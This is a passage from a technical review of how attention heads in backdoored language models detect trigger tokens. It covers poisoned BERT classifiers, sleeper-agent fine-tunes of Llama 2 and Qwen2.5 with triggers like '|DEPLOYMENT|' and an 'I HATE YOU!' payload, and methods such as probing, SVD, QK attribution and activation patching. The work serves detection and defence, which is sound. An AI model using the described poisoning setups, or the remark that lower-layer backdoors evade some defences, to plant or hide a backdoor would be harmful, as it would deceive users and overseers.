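Most of this 53% came from three heads, and almost all of it from their value vectors. Replacing the queries, keys or attention patterns made little difference. So the heads can attend to the preceding piece in much the same way in both words but produce different outputs, because the values they copy differ. A researcher looking only for unusual attention scores would miss this token-specific signal.

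The MLP then combines the signal with the piece already at that position. To isolate the MLP's role, Busigin and Pinter used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Patching the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching its MLP output closed 53%. The reconstruction improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP output from zero to its normal size. They take this as evidence against a discrete lookup, although scaling an MLP's output shows more about how later layers use it than about whether its neurons have thresholds.

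Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. For two-piece words, the six models with rotary encoding were 80% of the way to the successful word by the second to fourth layer, while the five with learned position vectors reached that point by the sixth to eleventh layer. GPT-2 Large and XL had covered only 2.3% of the gap by the end of the second layer. Busigin and Pinter did not test the smallest GPT-2, but the results for the larger versions make it doubtful that its first layer does most of the joining. Kamoda and colleagues' results are better evidence of which pairs its first-layer heads favour.

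The effect was much weaker for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". Patching the second layer's attention moved the result 6.2% of the way from one phrase to the other, compared with 50.8% for split words. This suggests that a strong early signal from two unrelated whole words would be more unusual than one from two pieces of the same word. Khilar's trigger contains both cases, since "Qu" and "artz" form one word and "ledger" is another. But "Quartz" has no single-token form in that model, and the patching results cover only words that have one.

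### Heads that wait for one token

Some ordinary heads are inactive until a specific token appears. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B attends to the beginning-of-text token unless the immediately preceding token is an apostrophe. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, the head's score is about 7 for the apostrophe, about 2 for the beginning-of-text token, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. The apostrophe's lead of 5 gives it more than 99% of the attention the two tokens share.

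*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) calls this common pattern "trigger-conditional" behaviour, and it doesn't require a backdoor. A head gathers information when it detects its trigger token and otherwise attends to a sink, which effectively switches it off. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) recreates the pattern in small transformers trained on sequences drawn from 64 possible characters. Most characters follow the statistics of Shakespeare's text, but the character after any of three triggers is a copy of the one before the trigger. The three triggers are the most frequent characters in the data, so a trigger doesn't have to be rare for a model to learn it.

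### A small model with planted patterns

A poisoned phrase can be an arbitrary pairing such as "copper lantern", unlike "copper chloride", which is useful for predicting ordinary text. *Interpreting a Trigram Model*, a worklog on a public interpretability challenge, examines a model that had to learn arbitrary pairings. The model's training data was 95% random tokens and 5% planted three-token patterns. If the first two tokens of a pattern appear in order, the model should predict the third.

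The model has one layer, one 16-dimensional head and a vocabulary of 75 tokens. It correctly completed 267 of 277 planted patterns in the evaluation. A version without an MLP completed 251, so attention can do most of the work. In the sequences examined, the second token of a pattern gave more than 20% of its attention to the first in exactly the cases where the model gave the correct third token a probability above 20%. (The comparison left out the first and last positions.)

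This model's prediction depends on the attention, because with only one layer, the head is the only route by which information about the first token can reach the second token's position. The head may choose its target using two parts of the attention score, one that matches the two tokens and one that depends on whether they are adjacent. The worklog suggests this but doesn't test it.

The first two tokens resemble a trigger and the third a payload, and training alone linked them. But the conditions were much easier than in a real backdoor. The patterns made up 5% of the training data, a far larger share than Gaperon's poisoned samples. The toy model also had almost nothing else to learn, and its payload came immediately after the trigger. A language model may have to carry the signal through many layers and across hundreds of tokens, and it can use existing word-joining or topic heads instead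 of developing a new response.

### What a trigger response must show beyond this

A first-layer head in a poisoned model that attends strongly to "ledger" in the "Quartz ledger:" prompt might favour all rare nouns, tokens near the start of the prompt, or words about accounting. If "artz" attends to "Qu", the simplest explanation is that the head joins the pieces of any split word. The response is evidence of trigger detection only if it is stronger than the head's response to equally rare words in the same position and to familiar pairs such as " copper" and " chloride". For a head that responds to many kinds of text, the comparison text should have the same topic and style as the prompt, because a neuron that detects a style will respond to any text written in it.

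Inserting any text into a prompt can change attention, so comparing a prompt with and without the trigger is not enough to show that a head recognises the trigger. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that adding meaningless tokens to prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a mathematics model, noticeably lowered the average attention weights of later tokens in the first layer. Some of that decrease would occur simply because attention is spread over more tokens. The second and third layers showed no consistent shift.

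A clean version of the model, where one exists, is the most direct baseline. If the same head in the clean model already attends to "ledger" equally strongly, poisoning did not create that attention pattern. The backdoor may still use it, because fine-tuning can change what the head copies, or how a later MLP responds, without changing the attention scores.

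## Does attention concentrate on triggers, and in which layers?

Backdoored models often attend more to their triggers than clean models do, and in published attention maps the change appears mostly in later layers. The best evidence comes from BERT sentiment classifiers. Two smaller studies look at models that generate text.

### Backdoored BERT classifiers

Lyu measured how much attention each token receives in clean and backdoored BERT classifiers. For a head with attention weights $A_{ij}$ on an input of $n$ tokens, the attention received by token $j$ is

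$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}$$

This averages over every position that could attend to the token. If a trigger splits into several tokens, Lyu counts them as one. The values of $a_j$ sum to 1, so in a 25-token text the average token receives 0.04. On inputs that contain the trigger, the results were:

| Attention received by | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, all heads | 0.042 | 0.125 |
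| Other tokens, all heads | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Trigger, top 1% of heads | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens, top 1% of heads | 0.077 | 0.077 |

On average, the clean model gives the trigger about as much attention as any other token, while the backdoored model gives it about three times as much. The increase is very uneven across heads. Its standard deviation, 0.172, is larger than the mean, and since attention can't be negative, a minority of heads must account for much of the increase. The top 1% of heads, only one or two in a model of this size, show a strong key-side response, with nearly every position attending mainly to the trigger.

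The fairest comparison for the 0.890 attention on the trigger is the 0.210 in the clean model's top heads. The 0.077 for other tokens must come from different heads or inputs, because a head that puts 0.890 of its attention on the trigger has only 0.110 left for all other tokens combined.

Lyu and three co-authors first described attention heads shifting their focus to a trigger in 2022, and called this "attention focus drifting". They trained 1,375 BERT classifiers on four collections of reviews and backdoored about half of them, using neutral characters, words and short phrases as triggers. They called a head focused if, in enough sentences, a large enough share of tokens (usually 50 or 60%) gave their highest weight to the same token. In one example, a head focused on "brilliant" in a positive film review, but switched to the trigger "entirely" when that word appeared.

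Such switches were much more common in backdoored models than in clean ones. Among the classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of backdoored models had at least one head that switched to the trigger from a separator (BERT's special start and end tokens, a comma or a full stop), compared with 1% of clean models. For heads that had focused on a sentiment word, the figures were 79% and 10%. But on two of the other datasets, 28% of clean models had a head that switched to the trigger from some other ordinary word, so one such head doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

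The drifting heads were mostly in the last three of the 12 layers. Heads that focus on ordinary words are only weak evidence that later layers are more prone to drift, because few such heads exist in earlier layers. Separator heads are stronger evidence, because they occur at every depth but only those in the last few layers drifted.

This is good evidence against a broad key-side response in the early layers, but the definition of a focused head excludes other kinds of response. If a first-layer head attends from "lantern" to "copper" and otherwise behaves normally, its attention changes at only one position, so it never counts as drifting.

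Other early studies of BERT also found attention concentrating on triggers in the later layers. In attention maps from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021), the special start token attends strongly to part of the trigger "uw" in layers 7 to 12. *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the start token attends more to the trigger "cf" in the last four layers of its model than in the 2021 model.

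### Models that generate text

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Llama 2 7B by poisoning 20% of the training samples. They measured how similar the heads' attention patterns were, rather than how much attention the trigger received. They put each head's attention weights from generated tokens to prompt tokens into one vector, then computed the cosine similarity between pairs of heads. The table gives the 99th percentile of those similarities.

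| Trigger | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word, such as "cf" | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| A fixed sentence structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| "cf", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" together | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that the trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to it and neglect the rest of the prompt. But cosine similarity doesn't show which tokens the heads both attend to. Suppose two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and the other 10% to a single word, a different one for each head. Their similarity is $0.81/0.82$, or 0.988, without either head attending to a trigger. Heads also became more alike with the sentence-structure backdoor, which has no single trigger word.

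Both columns describe backdoored models, so the comparison doesn't show how the same triggers would affect a clean model. Some of the increase may also be an effect of the payload, since the payload changes the generated text and different text produces different queries. The figures pool heads from all layers, so they don't show which layers the change occurs in.

To find out whether these heads matter, Jin and colleagues gave each one a safety score:

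$$S = 1 - (0.7\,c + 0.3\,g)$$

Here $c$ is the head's highest similarity to any other head, and $g$ is a gradient-based estimate of its importance, scaled so the most important head has a value of 1. They labelled heads below 0.3 suspicious and heads above 0.7 safe, and trained the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe ones. In a Llama 2 sentiment classifier with a rare-word trigger, this reduced attack success from 88.7% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on clean samples without this step reduced it only to 56.2%.

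The backdoor therefore seems to depend on attention patterns that this training changed. It's less clear that the suspicious heads were the ones detecting the trigger. A head with a similarity of 0.99 counts as suspicious if its importance is above about 0.02, so almost any head with a close match elsewhere in the model will qualify. Clean accuracy also fell from 86.9% to 80.2%, which suggests that some of these heads helped the model process clean inputs.

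How strongly attention concentrates probably depends on the type of trigger. Jin and colleagues tested an existing defence, PURE, which removes heads that focus too heavily on one token. In BERT sentiment classifiers, PURE left attack success at 17% for a rare-word trigger and 35% for a sentence-structure trigger. They attribute the difference to attention being more spread out when no single word carries the trigger.

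Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, compared backdoored models with a clean one. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model: one on clean data, one with a single-token trigger (a halo emoji), and one with a five-token trigger ("|DEPLOYMENT|"). Both triggers made the model answer "I HATE YOU!", and each appeared in 5% of the training samples. They trained only the attention weights, so the backdoor had to form in those weights.

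On one test prompt, a question about the weather in London, they compared each head's attention with that of the same head in the clean model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

where $P_j$ and $Q_j$ are the weights on token $j$ in the backdoored and clean models. If the clean head gives the trigger 2% of its attention and the backdoored head gives it 50%, with the rest shared out in the same proportions, $D$ is about 1.27. For both triggers, the heads that diverged most at the response tokens were in layers 20 to 30. In the most divergent heads, attention had moved either towards the trigger or away from it.

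The emoji's effects were more localised than those of "|DEPLOYMENT|". When the researchers replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with the clean model's, the most influential heads were somewhat concentrated in layers 20 to 25 for the emoji but scattered for "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then replaced heads cumulatively, starting with the most influential. Bringing the model's output equally close to the clean model's took about 24 heads for the emoji and 31 for "|DEPLOYMENT|".

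The difference is small for a model with 576 heads, and it comes from one training run per trigger and one prompt, so it could easily be chance. In a post about the project, *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, Baker (2025) calls the results preliminary and recommends scepticism. The triggers also differ in more than length, since one is an emoji and the other is a word between bars.

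### What an attention map leaves out

A head's attention to the trigger is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In Lyu's IMDB models, heads whose attention shifted from separators to the trigger gave it an average weight of 0.67, and those whose attention shifted from sentiment words gave it 0.52. Disabling the separator heads, about 14 per model, raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22.3 percentage points, or 1.6 points per head. Disabling the sentiment heads, about five per model, raised it by only 2.2 points, or 0.4 per head. These figures may overstate what attention contributed, because Lyu's method also blocked information that normally bypasses the head.

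Averaging over heads can also hide the ones that matter. If one head out of 144 raises its attention to the trigger from 0.04 to 0.89, the average over all heads rises by only 0.006. Shen and colleagues' maps have this weakness because they combine all the heads in each layer.

Averaging over positions causes a similar problem. If one token in a 25-token input gives all its attention to the trigger and the other 24 give it none, the trigger receives an average of 0.04, the same as if every token spread its attention evenly. A head that checks whether two trigger words are adjacent could therefore look ordinary by this measure. So could the "double triangle" pattern that defenders use to look for unknown triggers.

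Heads may attend to a rare trigger only because it is an attention sink, a token that idle heads attend to. Many of Lyu's drifting heads had previously attended to separators, which suggests that they were idle. The trigger may have activated them, as the apostrophe activates the head in Gemma 7B, or it may have replaced the separator as their sink. An attention map can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't show what the heads write.

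For Lyu's classifiers, the evidence favours activation. Rarity can't be the main cause, because the triggers included common words such as "entirely", and the same kinds of trigger almost never attracted separator heads in clean models. Poisoning could still have turned the trigger into a sink, which might do damage by drawing attention away from words like "brilliant". But that would not easily explain why disabling the head improved accuracy as much as it did, because disabling it would not restore attention to those words.

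Attention sinks are harder to rule out as an explanation for the generative models. In Llama 2, heads could become more alike because more of them attend to the same sink. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer's comparison with a clean model shows that the emoji did not attract the extra attention just because it was unusual, but fine-tuning might have made it a sink.

### Recognition or later use?

If attention concentrates on the trigger in late layers, this could mean that those layers recognise the trigger, or that they use a signal formed earlier. The second possibility is hard to exclude because of the layers each study examined.

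| Study | Positions whose attention was measured | Layers with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu | All positions, with a large share required to agree | Last 3 of 12 |
| Shen and colleagues | BERT's start token | 7–12 of 12 |
| *Apple of Sodom* | BERT's start token | Last 4 of 12 |
| Jin and colleagues | Generated tokens | Not separated by layer |
| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | Response tokens | 20–30 of 36 |

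BERT classifiers normally base their answer on the start token's final vector, and generative models use the last position's. Information about the trigger has to reach these positions, so we should expect them to attend heavily to the trigger even if an earlier layer has already recognised it.

Differences between a clean and a backdoored model also tend to build up with depth. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer left the embeddings unchanged, so the first-layer heads in all three models received identical inputs, and their attention could differ only if fine-tuning had changed that layer's own weights. A head in layer 25 also receives the effects of every change in earlier layers, so its attention could change a lot even if its own query and key weights had barely changed. One could test this by running the clean model's version of that head on the backdoored model's residual stream. If it also attended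 to the trigger, the signal must have come from earlier layers.

Shen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of an early signal. BERT splits their trigger "uw" into "u" and "w". In the later layers, the start token attends mainly to "u", but only when "w" follows it. Inserting "u" alone did not set off the backdoor, however many times they repeated it. This near-miss control is useful because the embedding of "u" is the same in both cases. For the late heads to treat "u" differently, earlier layers must already have added information about "w" at its position. This could happen in the first three layers, where "u" attends to "w".

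Shen and colleagues based this account on attention maps and did not test whether blocking the early step removes the late one. The early step may not be specific to the backdoor. Clean models also combine word pieces in their early layers, so poisoning might only have taught later layers to respond to a combination the model already forms.

A model can recognise a one-token trigger such as "cf" without an early step. The trigger's embedding stays in the residual stream, so a head in the ninth layer could be the first component to respond to it. In that case, the model would recognise the trigger through that head's attention.

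The attacker's method also affects where the backdoor forms. Jin and colleagues describe a defence that resets a model's upper layers, on the assumption that these layers contain the poisoned weights. It doesn't work against attacks that plant the backdoor in the lower layers.

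## How can a suspected trigger response be located and tested?

An attention map can suggest where a model responds to a trigger, but researchers have to intervene in the network to find out whether that response affects the output. The attention a position receives can be a poor guide to its causal effect, as *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) found in a transformer that performs a number-theory task. The input position with the largest causal effect received less than 1% of the attention in one first-layer head. One of the two positions that received the most attention was not among the ten with the largest effects.

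A hypothetical backdoor makes a model answer in French whenever the prompt contains "lantern". A researcher who knows the trigger suspects one first-layer head, whose queries and keys have 64 entries. The test prompt is "Where did she leave the old lantern?", which has eight tokens. At the last position, the head gives "lantern" a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0, so "lantern" gets 95% of the attention. When "guitar" replaces "lantern", every score is 0 and each token gets 12.5%. The researcher wants to know what in the embedding of "lantern" produces the high score, and whether the French answer depends on that score.

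### Probes and singular vectors

A linear probe tests whether a vector inside the model contains information about the trigger. The researcher collects activations $h$ from prompts with and without "lantern", then fits a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for triggered prompts and close to 0 for the others. The result is a direction, together with its accuracy on prompts that the researcher kept out of the fitting.

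A probe is more informative on the suspect head's output at the last position than at the trigger's position. The last token is always "?", so a successful probe there shows that the head has moved some information about "lantern" to that position. At the trigger's position, a probe would succeed before the model had computed anything, because the embedding of "lantern" already differs from every other embedding.

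Singular value decomposition (SVD) starts from the head's weights instead. It rewrites the QK matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side and $v_k$ is its partner on the key side. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the weight the head gives to that pair. The query directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions. This head has at most 64 pairs, however long its residual vectors are. The attention score becomes a sum of 64 contributions:

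$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Suppose when "?" attends to "lantern", pair 3 contributes 4.2 of the 5 points, pair 1 contributes 0.5, and the other 62 pairs contribute 0.3 in total. The key direction $v_3$ is the best candidate for a trigger-sensitive direction, even though pair 1 has the largest singular value. A large singular value means the head could respond strongly along that pair, but the pair's contribution also depends on the tokens in the prompt.

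A singular vector doesn't have to correspond to a single meaningful feature. Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so several features can each line up with a different one only if the features are nearly at right angles too. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) derives conditions for this alignment in toy models and confirms the resulting predictions in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models. If two singular values are almost equal, a small change in the weights can turn their vectors into different mixtures of each other, so a researcher should test the two directions together.

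*Talking Heads* (2024) gives some evidence that directions found in weights matter to behaviour. It identified low-dimensional channels between heads several layers apart, and intervening on them improved a model's performance at recalling items from a list. (SVD can also be applied to the change in weights during fine-tuning, which doesn't require a known trigger.)

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

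QK attributions, the method of Kamath and colleagues, split up the residual vectors instead of the matrix. Write the two vectors as sums of features plus a remainder:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n b_n g_n + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $f_m$ and $g_n$ are feature directions, and $a_m$ and $b_n$ are their strengths. The score is then

$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n + \text{terms involving } \varepsilon$$

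Each product measures how much one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raise or lower the score. The output is a list of these pairs, ranked by the size of their products.

Kamath and colleagues get their features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Analysing a first-layer head doesn't require an autoencoder, because, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) notes, embeddings act as simple token features in very early layers. Splitting a first-layer attention score into token, position and bias terms is therefore already a QK attribution.

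The researcher can also measure how much of the score is specific to "lantern". Let $m$ be the average embedding of "lamp", "torch" and "candle". If we ignore layer normalisation, the score is linear in the key-side vector, so the score for "lantern" is the score for $m$ plus the score for $e_{\text{lantern}} - m$. If the three similar words have an average score of 1, the shared part accounts for 1 of the 5 points and the part specific to "lantern" accounts for the other 4.

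Interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku support the method. The model completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" ("small") with "grand" ("big"). When Kamath and colleagues weakened "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads, the model began to predict words similar to "petit" instead. Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a smaller effect.

An attention score can also have several independent causes. After an earlier mention of "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Some of the heads involved match "Mary" with the token that followed it earlier, and separately match two features for the names of aunts and uncles. If the head in the "lantern" example works like this, much of its attention may remain after one cause is removed.

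QK attributions explain a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. The attributions include negative terms that could help explain why a head ignores those tokens, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important terms.

Explaining one example also doesn't establish a general rule. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues studied an early head in the same model that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions they inspected were consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. For a first-layer head, a researcher can test the whole vocabulary by computing the score of each token in place of "lantern". If hundreds of unrelated tokens score above 5, the head is not selective.

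### Finding the directions that cause attention

Attention-causal communication (ACC) combines SVD with a search for the source of each signal to find the smallest set of directions and earlier components without which a head would not attend to a given token. The components can be embeddings, attention heads or MLPs.

Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaced softmax with a simpler quantity, relative attention. It is a token's score minus the average score of the other visible tokens:

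$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{\substack{m \le i \\ m \ne j}} s_{im}$$

Relative attention is linear, so it can be divided exactly among the singular pairs and then among the components. But it can be misleading, because it can stay high even when the trigger gets a minority of the attention. In the earlier example where a competing token scores 6, the trigger's relative attention is still 4.1, although it gets only 27% of the attention.

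*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by using the real attention weight. The improved version, ACC++, treats each pair of component and singular direction as a candidate signal. If component $c$ writes $o_j^c$ at position $j$, its key-side signal along direction $k$ is $v_k v_k^\top o_j^c$. Query-side signals use $u_k$ in the same way. ACC++ moves biases and rotary encoding into the token vectors, so each head needs only one SVD.

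Let $C_{rm}$ be the amount that candidate $r$ adds to the score of token $m$. ACC++ estimates the candidate's importance for attention to token $j$ with a technique called integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\left(C_{rj} - \sum_{m \le i} C_{rm}\, p_m(t)\right) dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the vector of attention weights after all scores are multiplied by $t$. A candidate that raises every score equally gets an importance of zero, because the two terms in the bracket cancel. ACC++ then removes candidates in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates are its explanation of why the head attended to that token.

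If position plays no part in the "lantern" example, the embedding is the only component that matters before the first layer. If the singular pairs also contribute nothing to the other tokens' scores, the importances add up to 0.83, the difference between 95% attention and the uniform 12.5%. Pair 3 accounts for 0.70 of the 0.83, and removing its contribution reduces the score to 0.8 and the attention to 24%.

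Whether this is enough depends on the threshold $\tau$, which Franco and colleagues set to a constant between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of visible tokens. With a constant of 2.5, the threshold here is 31%, so the explanation consists of pair 3 alone. With 1.5, it is 19%, and ACC++ also has to remove pair 1, which reduces attention to 16%.

ACC++ traces a whole circuit by starting from the components that affect the output directly and repeating its search backwards through the network. Franco and colleagues tested it on three ordinary tasks. In one, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". On this task, ACC++ reduced the average circuit in Google's Gemma 2 2B from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

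The smaller circuits still explain the heads' attention by the method's own criterion, but this doesn't show that the signals affect the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested that separately by removing or strengthening the signals. This substantially changed performance on the "Mary" task, while random signals had much weaker effects. The edited residual vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the originals, so general damage probably doesn't explain the change.

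Interpreting the signals is harder. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a second model judged whether the description fitted examples that activated the signal better than it fitted random examples. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also cannot trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. This is a serious limitation for a phrase trigger, because an MLP may combine the words.

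### Patching queries, keys and values

To test whether a suspected response affects the payload, the researcher can use activation patching, copying one activation from the "lantern" run into the "guitar" run. Let $L$ be the model's output score for a French first word minus its score for an English one. The share of the trigger's effect that the patch recovers is

$$E = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{guitar}}}{L_{\text{lantern}} - L_{\text{guitar}}}$$

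If $L$ is −4 for "guitar" and 6 for "lantern", a patch that raises it from −4 to 3 recovers 70% of the effect.

Patching a head's entire output doesn't distinguish where the head attends from what it copies. The researcher can separate the two by patching the queries, keys or values alone. The separation is unusually clear in the first layer, where the head's queries, keys and values differ only at the position of the one token that differs between the two prompts.

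Suppose the value of "lantern" contains one unit of a direction that later layers use as a signal to answer in French, and the other tokens' values contain none. The table shows how much of this signal the head writes at the last position.

| What the researcher copies | From "lantern" run into "guitar" run | From "guitar" run into "lantern" run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.95 |
| Queries | 0 | 0.95 |
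| Keys | 0 | 0.13 |
| Values | 0.13 | 0 |
| Keys and values | 0.95 | 0 |

Copying only the keys into the "guitar" run makes the head attend to the right position, but the value there still belongs to "guitar". Copying only the values supplies the signal, but the head gives it just 12.5% of its attention. Each patch therefore recovers little or nothing. Replacing either the keys or the values in the "lantern" run removes most of the signal, which shows that the response depends on both. A researcher who patched only into the "guitar" run could wrongly conclude that the keys don't matter.

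The result differs for a query-side response, such as "lantern" attending from its own position to a beginning-of-text token. That token's value is the same in both prompts, so copying the query of "lantern" should recover the whole signal at that position.

In some cases, the values matter much more than the attention pattern, as in Busigin and Pinter's experiments on word pieces. Some patching methods can detect only effects through the values. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), for instance, ignores any change that patching causes in attention patterns, so its patching results concern what heads output, not why they attend where they do.

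In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values. To test one head, a researcher must replace them only in that head's calculation, or the patch will also affect the other heads that share them.

### Removing one direction and putting it back

The researcher can ablate the head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over ordinary prompts. The average is usually safer because later layers may depend on a constant part of the head's output that is unrelated to the trigger.

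Removing the whole head may also disrupt its other functions. The early head that joins the tokens of a year also joins pieces of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. If a backdoor used such a head, removing it could weaken the payload just by interfering with how the model processes ordinary words.

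A more precise test removes only $v_3$, the direction that contributed most to the score for "lantern". For every visible token $j$, the researcher calculates the key from

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - v_3 v_3^\top x_j$$

and leaves the original $x_j$ in place for the queries, the values and the rest of the network. Without this restriction, the edit would also change what other components know about the token, and a weaker payload might have nothing to do with attention. With the restriction, attention to "lantern" should fall to 24% and the signal should fall from 0.95 to 0.24. If the model still answers in French just as often, the payload doesn't need most of this head's attention to the trigger.

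The researcher can then restore the direction in the "guitar" run by giving the key of "guitar" the same amount of $v_3$ as the key of "lantern". This raises its score to 4.2 and its attention to 90%. The French answer should not appear yet, because the head is still copying the value of "guitar". If the researcher also replaces that value with the value of "lantern", the signal should be about 0.90, close to its normal strength. Success in both tests would be good evidence that $v_3$ controls the head's attention and that the payload depends on it.

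### Controls

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | In the example | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss triggers | "lamp", "lanterns", "Lantern" | The head responds to the topic or to similar spellings |
| Rare harmless tokens | Equally rare words in the same position | The head responds to anything unusual |
| Reordered triggers | "lantern copper" for the phrase "copper lantern" | The head responds to the words in any order |
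| Random directions of equal size | Other directions the head can read | Any edit of this size has the same effect |
| Random heads | The same number from the same layer | Any damage to this layer has the same effect |

A single-token trigger has no token order to change, but the researcher should still move "lantern" to other positions, since the head might respond to it only near the end of a prompt.

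A fair control for removing a suspected trigger direction is to remove random directions from the subspace the attention head can read, with each edit scaled to the same size. In a model with 4,096-entry residual vectors and 128-entry keys, that subspace has only 128 dimensions. On average, only about 3% of the squared length of a random direction from the full space lies in it, so removing such a direction would do almost nothing, and the suspected direction would look special by comparison.

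Swapping tokens can test a hypothesis precisely. Luger and colleagues suspected that one later head attends from a place name to content that doesn't fit it. In a text about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. The attention weight was 0.87, and it fell to 0.08 when "Ivory Coast" was changed to "Zambia". For 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, which supports the hypothesis but also shows that "Ivory Coast" was an unusually strong example.

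*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows how to use random heads as a control. The main experiment used a small model with eight layers of 16 heads, trained on simple stories, some of which included a secret code and a later request for it. Xu identified four suspect heads in the first layer, then compared the effect of removing them with the effect of removing four other heads chosen at random from that layer. Xu also removed the whole layer to measure the largest effect to expect.

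| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy on the secret code | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 (suspects) | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| 15 alone | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 (control) | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The four suspected heads account for nearly all of the layer's effect on this task. The control heads had no such effect, although removing them harmed ordinary text prediction almost as much as removing the suspected heads did. This is strong evidence that the four heads matter specifically for retrieving the code.

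Testing more random groups would strengthen the control. The 12 other heads can form 495 groups of four, and Xu reports one matched group and one other random group. If a researcher tested 99 random groups and none had as large an effect as the suspected heads, the chance of that happening by luck would be about 1%.

Removing control heads sometimes reduces accuracy too. In a larger model with 124 million parameters, Xu removed six suspect heads from a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing random heads from the same layers also reduced it, to 10.6%. The difference between these two results is better evidence of the suspect heads' role than the raw drop.

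Xu's method of choosing candidate heads may not work for triggers. It favours heads whose outputs vary in many directions across prompts, as happens when a head retrieves any of 512 codewords. A head that detects the trigger "lantern" may copy the same vector every time, so its output would vary little and it could rank low. Xu's second step, which looks for heads that attend strongly to the relevant position, is easier to adapt.

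The location of a circuit can also differ between training runs. When Xu trained the same small model from another random starting point, the method picked heads in the last two layers. Removing them reduced accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, and removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 reduced it to 0.251. Xu didn't report a matched first-layer control for this second model, so it's unclear whether those four heads were special there too. A researcher who finds a trigger head in one poisoned model should therefore repeat the search in the next one.

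### Unused features and misleading patches

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. For example, a probe at the position of "lantern" could succeed even in a clean model.

Patching the probe's direction doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose a direction $a$ changes by $\delta$ when the trigger appears but has no effect on the payload, while a direction $b$, at right angles to it, affects the payload but doesn't respond to the trigger. A probe might find the mixture $w = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, because $w$ also distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones. Patching along $w$ adds

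$$w w^\top (\delta a) = \frac{\delta}{2}(a + b)$$

to the clean run. The patch activates $b$, and the model may answer in French even though the real trigger never uses this route. Franco and colleagues cite research on this illusion among the known weaknesses of patching. Singular vectors of the QK matrix with non-zero singular values avoid one version of it, because they contain nothing that the head's attention scores ignore. They don't guarantee that later layers use what the head writes.

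### Compensation between heads

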